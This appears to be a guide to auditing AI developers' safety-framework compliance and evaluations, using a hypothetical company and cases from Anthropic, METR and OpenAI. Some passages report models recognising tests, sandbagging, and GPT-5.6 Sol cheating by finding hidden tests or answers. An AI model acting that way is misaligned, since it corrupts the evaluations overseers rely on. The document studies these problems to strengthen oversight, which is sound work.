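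A late form doesn't prove that nobody made a decision. The officer may have approved the release in a meeting on 4 June, and an email or the other people at the meeting could confirm this. Without such evidence, the assessor should count the approval as missing, because otherwise a company could improve its results by losing unfavourable records. AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, has a similar rule for audit samples. If an auditor can't carry out either the planned test of a control or a suitable alternative on a selected item, the item counts as a failure of the control.

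### Design and operation

A control can fail because it is badly designed, even if everyone follows it. Larkfield's form can be signed before anyone attaches the results, and its deployment system will release a model that has no form. The assessor can report both weaknesses without examining any releases. A better design would block the release of any version that lacked its own evaluation and approval.

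*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that an auditor can judge only the design of controls from written procedures. To find out whether the controls work, the auditor needs interviews, walkthroughs and records of incidents. The paper gives the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and incident-handling procedures but left known security flaws unpatched, and attackers used them.

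At Larkfield, the assessor would look in the records for signs of real work. If an employee ticked all 30 boxes on a release checklist within a minute, the checklist is weak evidence of what anyone checked. A decision record is more convincing if it includes the objections people raised and why the officer accepted or rejected them.

If an escalation log, where staff report problems to senior people, is empty, there may have been no problems, or staff may have kept quiet. The assessor can search incident reports and team messages for problems that should have reached the log. Anthropic's policy has included an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches, and in March 2026 Anthropic announced more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informal questions. The assessor could ask a random group of employees whether they know how to use these options, and trace what happened to a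 few past reports.

Interviews work best when the assessor asks people separately what they did for a particular release. Asking how releases normally work tends to produce a description of the written procedure. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. Employees may also hold back because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the company's success. Private interviews and anonymous surveys can help them speak openly.

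### How many cases to inspect

With only eight releases, the assessor should inspect them all. A random sample of three would miss a single faulty release five times out of eight.

Other controls operate too often for this. Suppose Larkfield's staff made 1,400 requests for access to model weights last year, and each needed a second person's approval. The assessor picks 59 requests at random and finds that all of them had approval. If 5% of all requests had lacked it, the chance of drawing 59 good ones would be:

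0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

This is just under 5%, so the assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. With 58 requests the chance would be 5.1%, which is why auditors often use 59. If one of the 59 had lacked approval, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to nearly 8%.

A limit of 5% may suit expense claims, but here it would allow up to 70 requests without approval, and a thief needs only one. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 cases with no missing approvals. Having software compare all 1,400 requests with the approvals would be better. Gomez and colleagues consider this kind of continuous auditing most suitable for controls on systems, but caution that it is expensive to set up and that somebody has to check the auditing software.

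The calculation works only if the sample is random and the list is complete. Under AUASB's standard, every item must have a chance of selection. If Larkfield's list leaves out emergency requests, no sample from it can show whether those had approval. The assessor should therefore compare the list with the storage system's own record of who opened the weights.

An auditor can also misjudge the cases in the sample. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, treats this risk separately from the risk that the sample is unrepresentative. An assessor who accepts backdated approvals as genuine will reach the wrong conclusion even after inspecting every case.

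For the eight releases, the assessor has to separate what happened last year from what is likely to happen next. If all eight were clean and the records are reliable, Larkfield kept its promises last year, and no statistics are needed. But eight cases say much less about how reliable the process is. The highest failure rate that would still produce eight clean releases 5% of the time is the value of *p* in this equation:

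(1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.31

The assessor can therefore be 95% confident only that the process fails in fewer than about 31% of releases. This assumes the process stays the same, but a new officer or a tighter schedule could change it. A deployment system that blocks unapproved models would give more assurance about the ninth release than the signatures on the previous eight.

### Reviewers, access and publication

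Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of organisation that could carry out a compliance review. The ratings are their own judgments, from May 2025.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Handling of sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
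| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

No type of firm does well on all three, so they suggest combining an accounting firm with an evaluation firm.

The paper divides the information a reviewer might see into four types. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural information includes written processes and approval emails. Operational information comes from watching and talking to staff, and technical information includes system logs and test results. More access lets reviewers reach firmer conclusions but creates security risks. The paper cites a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce these risks by recording which files a reviewer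 opens and keeping the most sensitive ones in a secure room.

The paper then sets out three versions of a review.

| | Minimal | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four types |
| Method | Grade the promises as written | Test a short list of controls | Test a detailed list of controls |
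| Public disclosure | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Private disclosure | None | A summary for selected outsiders, such as governments | Detailed results for selected outsiders |
| If the company is in breach | No delay to its work | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until more key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

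Homewood and colleagues think a leading developer could manage either of the first two versions for its first review. The minimal version is cheap and may help a company prepare for a better one, but it shouldn't reassure anyone else. A reviewer who saw only charts and minutes could not have found Larkfield's backdated form. A company that failed the review could also make the same public announcement as one that passed.

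The middle version is much better because the public learns the result and a bad result can delay work. But the paper counts system logs as technical information, so a reviewer might still miss that Larkfield had evaluated the wrong version of its model. Companies can mix the assessment versions, and adding a few timestamps to the middle one would take little effort.

Annual reviews give staff time to tidy up beforehand. A company can also tie reviews to events such as major releases, so that staff are most careful when the risk is highest. But a review before a release may delay it, so companies are likely to resist this.

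### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports

Some developers already pay outsiders to check parts of their organisation. To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an AI governance standard, auditors from a certification body check areas including its process for assessing risks and effects on people, its internal audits and its reviews by senior managers. The company defines which activities the certificate covers. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter check each year.

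Accounting firms issue SOC 2 reports under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The reports always cover security controls, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The audit firm Linford & Co explains that examiners usually test a sample of cases.

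An assessor can use some of this work. If Larkfield's Type 2 report covers the system that stores its model weights, the assessor may need to test fewer access requests. But the assessor normally couldn't learn from a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whether Larkfield ran its biology evaluation on the right model, whether 20% is a sensible threshold, or whether a filter can stop a determined attacker. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that developers had outside assurance on compliance with their safety frameworks.

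Anthropic has described its certifications as providing "independent validation of our risk framework", which people could easily misread as including its safety framework. Companies often advertise a certificate or report while sharing the details only under a confidentiality agreement, so the public may not know which systems the auditors examined.

Accountants are trying to add technical tests. Desai describes a new service that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification that involves retesting AI agents every quarter. The combination is closer to a substantive assessment, but a developer's promises about biological weapons would still need a separate review.

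### Relying on internal auditors

A developer's internal auditors can check far more releases and logs than a visiting assessor. Under professional standards, they report to the board and should have unrestricted access to records and staff. They also know the systems well, and sensitive data doesn't have to leave the company. But they work for the company, so an assessor can't accept their results without checking them.

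Financial auditors use a standard called ISA 610 to decide when to rely on internal auditors' work. They must consider whether the internal auditors are objective, competent and systematic. They must also do more of the work themselves where it involves more judgment, and repeat some of what the internal auditors did.

Larkfield's assessor could apply the same rules. If internal auditors who report to the board have checked the timestamps for all eight releases, the assessor might repeat the check on two releases chosen at random and accept the rest if the results match. The assessor should not rely on the auditors' work if they report to the officer who approves releases or helped design the approval form. The assessor should also decide directly whether testers made a serious effort to elicit the model's abilities, because that involves too much judgment to delegate.

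Internal audits can also go out of date. According to Gomez and colleagues, developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so a year-old audit could be three models behind. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, with a head of internal audit who sets the plan and brings in outside specialists. This can keep sensitive evidence inside the company, but the specialists may then see too little of it. When METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence.

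### Empty sign-offs, vague promises and missing systems

The officer who approves model releases can sign every form on time without reading anything. If the approval system shows that the officer opened a 60-page evaluation report two minutes before approving a release, the assessor should ask the officer what the report found and what result would have stopped the release. If the officer has approved eight models and never asked a question or sent anything back, the approval step probably adds little protection. Eight approvals with no refusals would not show this on their own, since all eight models may have been fine.

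Some promises are too vague for a reviewer to tell whether the company kept them. The reviewer should say so and leave them out of any count of promises kept. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that reviewers list the promises that need clearer wording, which would make the next review easier.

Other promises are clear but can't be tested from records. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says it will keep filters "at least as robust as" its first set of Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests and answers. An assessor would have to attack both the old and new filters to find out whether Anthropic has kept this promise. Anthropic also says in the policy that the specifics may change.

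The most dangerous gaps may be in systems that nobody thought to include in the assessment. A reviewer could have tested the biological-weapons filters on Anthropic's public products, found that they worked, and missed the contractors' exchanges in which the filters were off. To avoid this, an assessor can use computing bills and network records to list every place where the model runs, then check which safeguards apply in each.

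Anthropic found and disclosed that gap itself, partly to prompt other developers to look for similar ones. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review of the risk reports when Constantin reported on the disclosure.

### Judging whether a breach matters

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reported the results of the company's first review of its own compliance. The company's log of policy changes gives a fuller account and lists four shortfalls. The last column suggests what an outside assessor could ask for.

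| Shortfall | Anthropic's explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations finished three days late | Staff used the time to improve elicitation | Dates of earlier evaluations, and any changes to the model during the delay |
| Staff replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy | The new tasks were a better measure | Results on both sets of tasks |
| Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques | The risk of seriously underestimating the model was low | Scores from new runs with those techniques |
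| Tests in one area were not designed to establish a sixfold safety margin | No available method could predict the margin confidently | The data behind the rough predictions Anthropic used |

The late evaluations are the clearest breach and probably the least serious. The deadline was meant to catch dangerous abilities that a model might gain from further training or better elicitation, and the three-day delay added about 3% to a three-month interval. The delay would have mattered if the evaluation had shown that the model had passed a threshold, because Anthropic would have been using it for three extra days without the required safeguards. It would also matter more if the company had often missed deadlines. Under AUASB's definition, an auditor can treat a failure as an anomaly only if it is demonstrably unrepresentative, so Anthropic's word that this was a small lapse would not be enough.

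Anthropic judged that the delay and the other shortfalls posed minimal risk, partly because its evaluations showed its models were far enough from the thresholds. But some of those evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, and others could not establish the planned safety margin. These two less obvious shortfalls therefore weaken Anthropic's reason for judging that all four posed minimal risk. Anthropic may well have been right, since it says better elicitation would have improved results only slightly. Rerunning the affected evaluations would have been a good way to check.

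Simply counting four breaches would hide this difference. The assessor should explain what each promise was meant to prevent, whether another safeguard covered the gap, and what caused the breach. Knowing the cause can also help readers judge the company's remedy. Anthropic concluded that it needed better compliance tracking, which would help prevent missed deadlines, and more flexible rules, which make breaches less likely by requiring less. For example, it extended the interval between evaluations to six months, so an evaluation almost three months late under the old rule would have been on time under the new one.

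## Testing the quality and results of safety evaluations

An assessor may be able to confirm from Larkfield's records that staff ran the biology evaluation on the right model before release, but has to examine the test itself to find out whether it could have detected a dangerous model. It is best to start with the test's design and finish with the decision based on it, because a precise error bar is of little use if the test measures the wrong ability.

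### Relevance to the threat

To judge whether a test measures the right ability, the assessor needs a description of the attacker the developer is worried about. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier. If Larkfield is worried about similar attackers, its tasks should show whether the model can help with laboratory technique, which a quiz on textbook facts wouldn't do.

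A biologist can compare the tasks with the steps in the scenario and list any steps that no task covers. For cybersecurity tests, the Frontier Model Forum suggests asking whether "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, measure real attacking ability or only skill at puzzles. The difficulty also has to suit the threshold, because a dangerous model could score zero on tasks that are much harder than anything an attacker needs to do.

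According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, as if the score were the ability itself. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles from leading AI conferences and offers test designers a checklist. It warns that a high score on a poorly designed benchmark may be irrelevant or even misleading.

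A model's score is easier to interpret when compared with human scores. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its chemistry and biology scores only with those of other Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Larkfield's 10% would also be easier to interpret if the assessor knew whether trained biologists succeed in 15% of attempts or 90%.

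### Strength of elicitation

Larkfield's testers used plain prompts, so the assessor should ask what the model could do with search tools, more time to reason, or further training on similar problems. McCaslin and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which several such techniques each raised benchmark scores enough to rival those of much larger models. Moderately skilled attackers could use many of these techniques.

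An attacker can also keep trying. If the model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts at a task, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). They still have to recognise the right answer, which an amateur may not be able to do. But Larkfield should explain why it set its threshold as a success rate per attempt.

The assessor should also read transcripts of the model's failed attempts. Some failures will reflect a lack of ability, but others may have come from a crashed tool, a time limit or a refusal, any of which an attacker might get around.

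Nobody can prove that testers have brought out everything a model can do, but the assessor can check whether extra effort was still raising the score when the testers stopped. If the last day of work on prompts took Larkfield's model from 6% to 10%, another week might take it past 20%. The 10% is more believable as a measure of what the model can do if the last week of work changed nothing.

### Sample size and chance

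Two successes in 20 attempts is a rate of 10%, half of Larkfield's threshold. But the model's true success rate, which testers would find if they could repeat the test indefinitely, may be higher. The assessor can calculate the highest true rate, *p*, that would still produce two or fewer successes 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ + 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹ + 190*p*²(1 − *p*)¹⁸ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.28

The terms on the left are the chances of zero, one and two successes. So the assessor can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 28%, and it could easily be above 20%.

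A larger sample gives a more precise estimate. If Larkfield had made 100 attempts and the model had succeeded in ten, the rate would still be 10%, but the upper bound would fall to about 16%. That is below the threshold, at least for plain prompts. If the assessor then repeated the 100 attempts with better prompts and tools, and the model succeeded in 25, the rate would be above the threshold. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference between the two tests.

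| Test | Successes | Rate | 95% bound on the true rate | Conclusion | Larkfield's own file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts, small sample | 2 in 20 | 10% | At most 28% | The model may be past the threshold | Evaluation complete, score of 10%, signed |
| Plain prompts, larger sample | 10 in 100 | 10% | At most 16% | Below the threshold with plain prompts | Evaluation complete, score of 10%, signed |
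| Assessor's better elicitation | 25 in 100 | 25% | At least 18% | Past the threshold | Evaluation complete, score of 10%, signed |

An assessor who checked only procedure would reach the same favourable conclusion in all three cases.

Larkfield's framework requires stronger safeguards when the measured rate reaches 20%, so 25 in 100 would be enough to require them, even though the lower bound is 18% and the true rate could therefore be below 20%. Letting a company release a model whenever outsiders couldn't prove it was dangerous would also be a poor safety rule.

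Larkfield could have seen before it started that 20 attempts were too few. Even one success would have put the 95% upper confidence bound above the 20% threshold, so the model would have had to fail every time. With 50 attempts, the model could have succeeded five times and the bound would still have been just under 20%.

Developers often calculate error bars with a formula that works well for thousands of questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that on small tests the formula usually greatly understates the uncertainty. For two successes in 20, it gives an upper bound of 21% instead of 28%. For no successes in 20, the error bar has zero width, as if the testers had proved that the model can never succeed.

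These calculations also assume that the attempts are independent. If Larkfield's 100 attempts were ten tries at each of ten tasks, the model might have solved one task every time and the others never. The company would then have evidence about only ten tasks, and the upper bound on the share of such tasks the model can solve would be about 39%. The assessor therefore needs to know how many different tasks were tested as well as how many attempts were made.

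### The version tested

Records can show which version of a model the staff tested. The assessor also has to judge whether differences between that version and the released product could change the result. For example, Larkfield might give customers tools that its testers didn't have.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a cautious approach in which the company tested several versions of the model from different stages of training, including some without the usual safety training. Different versions did best in different areas, and many of the reported results for dangerous capabilities come from whichever version scored highest.

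The nonprofit SecureBio asks developers for a version of a model as close as possible to the released product and another without safety filters or safety training. The unprotected version shows what an attacker might be able to do after breaking the safeguards. But removing safety training can make a model worse at its tasks. McCaslin and colleagues cite two biology and chemistry tests on which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them. It is therefore safer to test both versions and use the higher score.

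### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, or take more risks because it treats the consequences as unreal. It may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.76 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 76% of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than its predecessors.

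The study shows that models can often recognise a test when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. The scores also depend on the method, since using the same questions for every model could lower a score by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers who report safety test results also report how recognisable the tests are.

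Developers more often count how many times a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model does this in safety evaluations and in ordinary use. The rates were similar except in a test of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The comparison can expose unrealistic tests, but the report acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to write code in a particular style only during tests, so that researchers could look for cases where it used that style without mentioning a test in its reasoning.

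Making tests more realistic can make them harder for a model to recognize, but only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares tests with records of the institute's own use of a coding agent. This lets researchers separate signs of a test in the environment, which they may be able to remove, from signs in the task itself. Some of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that nobody is likely to give a model yet, so a model could reasonably suspect a test even in a realistic environment.

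An assessor may be unable to reach a conclusion if a model often recognises that it is being tested. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, Apollo Research could not produce meaningful results on Claude Opus 4.6 because the model recognised its tests too often. Reporting this was better than publishing an unreliable favourable result, but a developer shouldn't count an inconclusive assessment as a pass.

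This problem affects tests of ability less than tests of behaviour. If Larkfield's model completes a difficult biology task without cheating, it has the ability, even if it recognised the test. If it fails, the assessor should look for signs that it underperformed deliberately, such as making errors on easy tasks when it can do harder ones.

### From result to decision

A good test can still provide weak evidence for the decision a developer bases on it. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an easy multiple-choice test on which untrained people score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert ability. One that scores above 60% may or may not have it, so the developer needs more testing. The developer should choose such cut-offs before seeing the results and state what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

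Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. The model's benchmark scores had roughly reached the level above which the benchmarks could no longer easily rule out that ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could fully do the job.

Anthropic reasonably looked for other evidence, because passing these tests didn't prove that the model could replace a researcher. But 16 employees is a small group, and they work for the company that wanted to release the model. An assessor should ask how Anthropic chose them and how many would have had to disagree to change the decision. Anthropic had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that compliance wouldn't depend on such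 subjective judgments. A developer that can't tell whether a model has passed a threshold can reasonably meet the stricter requirement anyway.

### Re-running tests and designing new ones

Checking a sample of the developer's results is the easiest way to find errors in them. At Larkfield, the assessor could start by regrading the 20 answers without seeing the original scores. McCaslin and colleagues explain that rigid marking can reject correct answers, for example because they use different units, and that AI graders tend to favour answers from models in their own family.

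The assessor could then repeat the 20 attempts with the original prompts, tools and settings. The two results needn't match exactly. If the true success rate is 10%, about an eighth of 20-attempt runs will have no successes and about an eighth will have four or more. It is therefore best to agree beforehand on how large a difference would need an explanation, and to make more attempts if the result is close to that threshold.

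An exact re-run also repeats any flaw in the design. OpenAI tested its o3 model and the earlier o1 on virology questions that each asked for a single answer, and both scored 59%. Repeating that test would probably have produced the same tie. SecureBio later tested both models using its recommended format, in which a model must identify every correct answer. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden an improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it.

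Assessors can find flaws like this with their own tests. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares each model's scores on those tasks with its scores on tasks SecureBio has shared. If a model does much better on the shared tasks, those tasks may have leaked into its training data. SecureBio also gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't train a model to do better on particular tasks.

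The developer can't check private test questions for mistakes, and an assessor may write a poor test as easily as a developer can. Another independent expert could review the questions in confidence. For Larkfield, the assessor might regrade all 20 answers, make 80 more attempts, repeat the test with stronger elicitation and then add a small set of private tasks.

### METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

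METR measures how well models work autonomously by estimating their time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and got very different estimates depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
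|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can reliably measure |

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In some cases, the model found ways to learn about hidden tests or expected answers.

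METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for software work it didn't do. Discarding those attempts avoids both problems but left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. All three estimates depend on METR having detected the cheating. METR adds that the prompts and exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

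METR had estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, compared with almost 900 times for GPT-5.6 Sol when the cheating attempts are discarded.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion may be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own evidence, so readers shouldn't treat it as the result of METR's test.

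METR was somewhat reassured because the model's bad behaviour was easy to see, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, it might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out which.

An assessor with results like these should publish all three estimates and their intervals, the scoring rule, the number of attempts flagged as cheating, and which tasks lost their data. Reporting only the 11.3-hour estimate would follow METR's usual rule but hide the main finding, that the test didn't produce a reliable measurement. If the decision depends on the time horizon, the assessor should fix the tasks, clarify the instructions and rerun the test. The conclusion about risk should appear separately, with its own evidence.

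The assessor should also disclose who could change the report. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of that review, but warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

### Reporting standards

STREAM gives developers a checklist of what to publish about each chemical or biological evaluation, with 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

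| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The attacker and ability in question, an example task, and scores that would indicate or rule out the ability |
| Test construction and scoring | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answers, and how graders worked |
| Elicitation | The model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits on computing |
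| Model performance | Average or best scores, uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How people or other models performed |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, disagreements, and the time allowed to consider the results |

Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing. A developer can leave out dangerous details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body confirms the relevant facts in the report. Larkfield could publish a redacted biology task this way.

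Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight and at least partially met another eight. None of the reports met the remaining seven. In particular, none included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a clear statement of what would have disproved its conclusions.

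All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. But for most of the evaluations, two people scored each criterion separately before discussing their differences, and the companies had a chance to object. The missing details on elicitation are the most serious gap, because without them readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough.

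STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test, so full marks should not be read as approval of the evaluation. Larkfield could get full marks by stating clearly that it used plain prompts, made 20 attempts and had no biologist review the tasks. That would still be useful, because an outsider could see at once how weak the evidence was.

### Whether weak tests deserve grades

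Critics who think evaluation science is too immature to support a verdict on substance will also object to grading individual evaluations. Two competent assessors might well grade the same evaluation differently. Companies and journalists may also repeat a published grade without the assessor's reservations, which would make the evidence look more scientific than it is.

This is a strong argument against a single safety score. If an assessor combined Larkfield's elicitation, sample size and test result into one score of 72%, readers couldn't tell which part was weak. The critics are also right that graders may not agree, so two graders should assess each evaluation separately and publish how often they differed.

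But developers already use these tests to decide whether to release models. If an assessor gives no grade, readers have only the developer's interpretation of the result. An assessor can grade weak evidence as weak, much as METR did when it refused to treat 11.3 hours as a robust estimate. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to grade their own evidence in a similar way. In their sample text, the developer labels each piece of evidence as primary, important, supporting or minor.

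Developers may welcome a weak grade. A company could commission a poor test, receive a grade of "inconclusive", and announce that outsiders had found no evidence of danger. The grading system therefore needs a rule for what happens when the evidence is weak.

### Separate grades for quality and result

The assessor could give each evaluation one grade for the quality of the test and another for the result. The quality grade would depend on whether the test could have shown that a model had crossed the threshold.

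| Test quality | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | A model past the threshold would very probably have shown it |
| Moderate | The test has weaknesses, but they probably don't change the conclusion |
| Low | The weaknesses could easily change the conclusion |
| Unusable | The result provides almost no information about the threshold |

An evaluation's most serious weakness should determine its quality grade. Averaging would let a large sample make up for irrelevant tasks, even though repeating an irrelevant task more times doesn't make the results more useful.

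The result would be "below" only if the whole plausible range of success rates was under the threshold, "above" if the measured rate reached it, and "unclear" otherwise.

The assessor should also state whether any error is likely to make the model look more or less capable than it is. Weak elicitation makes a low score hard to trust, but it doesn't invalidate a score above the threshold. Leaked questions, by contrast, can inflate a model's score.

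| Evaluation | Test quality | Result | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield, 2 in 20 with plain prompts | Low | Unclear | Score too low |
| Larkfield, 10 in 100 with plain prompts | Low | Below | Score too low |
| Larkfield, 25 in 100 with better elicitation | Moderate | Above | Score still possibly too low |
| METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | Unclear | Depends on how METR treats cheating |

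The moderate grade for 25 in 100 assumes that a biologist has found the tasks relevant to the threat.

Larkfield could then make it a rule to treat a model as below the threshold only if the result was "below" and the test quality was at least moderate. Ten successes in 100 with plain prompts would not be enough, so Larkfield would have to improve the test or apply the stronger safeguards before releasing the model.

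## Reviewing a developer's overall case that its risks are acceptable

Whether Larkfield should release its model depends on the company's filters, its security, the attackers it has in mind and where the model runs, as well as on the biology evaluation. Developers set out their reasoning about these factors in a risk report or safety case, and the assessor has to judge whether it supports their conclusion.

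### Taking the argument apart

Suppose Larkfield concludes that its latest model is very unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. The assessor can list the claims behind that conclusion and the assumptions each claim depends on.

| Claim | Larkfield's evidence | Unstated assumption | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives amateurs little help | 2 successes in 20 attempts | Testers tried as hard as an attacker would | A success rate of 20% or more with better tools |
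| Filters block dangerous requests | They blocked 95% in a test | Attackers word requests as the testers did | A disguise that reliably gets through |
| Staff catch users who get past the filters | They caught 90% in a drill | A disguise that fools the filters doesn't fool the staff | A disguise that fools both |
| Nobody can steal the weights | A security certificate | The certificate covers every copy | A copy on a contractor's server |

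The assessor can find the claims that the conclusion depends on by supposing each one false and checking whether the conclusion still holds. If the model turns out to be capable, Larkfield's case depends on its filters and staff. By its figures, the filters let through 5% of dangerous requests and staff miss 10% of those, so 0.5% succeed unnoticed. But if staff also miss every request that the filters miss, 5% succeed unnoticed, which is ten times as many. Larkfield's conclusion may therefore depend on the assumption, absent from its report, that filters and staff fail independently.

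The assessor should also check whether several claims rest on the same evidence, since one bad test could then undermine all of them. Missing risks are harder to spot, but it helps to list the ways the model could cause harm before reading Larkfield's list, and to compare the systems in the report with every place the model runs.

Finally, Larkfield should say what result of the biology evaluation would have stopped the release. If no plausible result would have, the evaluation isn't really part of the argument.

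### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a pipe carrying very hot air. About two years earlier, the defence company BAE Systems had delivered the Nimrod fleet's safety case, which should have identified dangers like this one.

The Nimrod Review (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, while giving the Ministry of Defence the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, indicated that it was satisfied even though it had failed to read BAE's reports or otherwise check its work.

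Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to complete rather than a search for problems with the aircraft.

A procedural assessor could have confirmed that the safety case existed and that an independent adviser had accepted it. Anyone who read the list of hazards could have seen that the work was unfinished, but it took an engineer to judge the danger from the pipe. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents and wanted to call them "risk cases" to keep attention on the risk.

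Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticizes safety cases more broadly, arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. An outside reviewer can correct for this only by trying to prove the developer wrong.

### METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and a review by METR, as practice for possible future duties under its policy.

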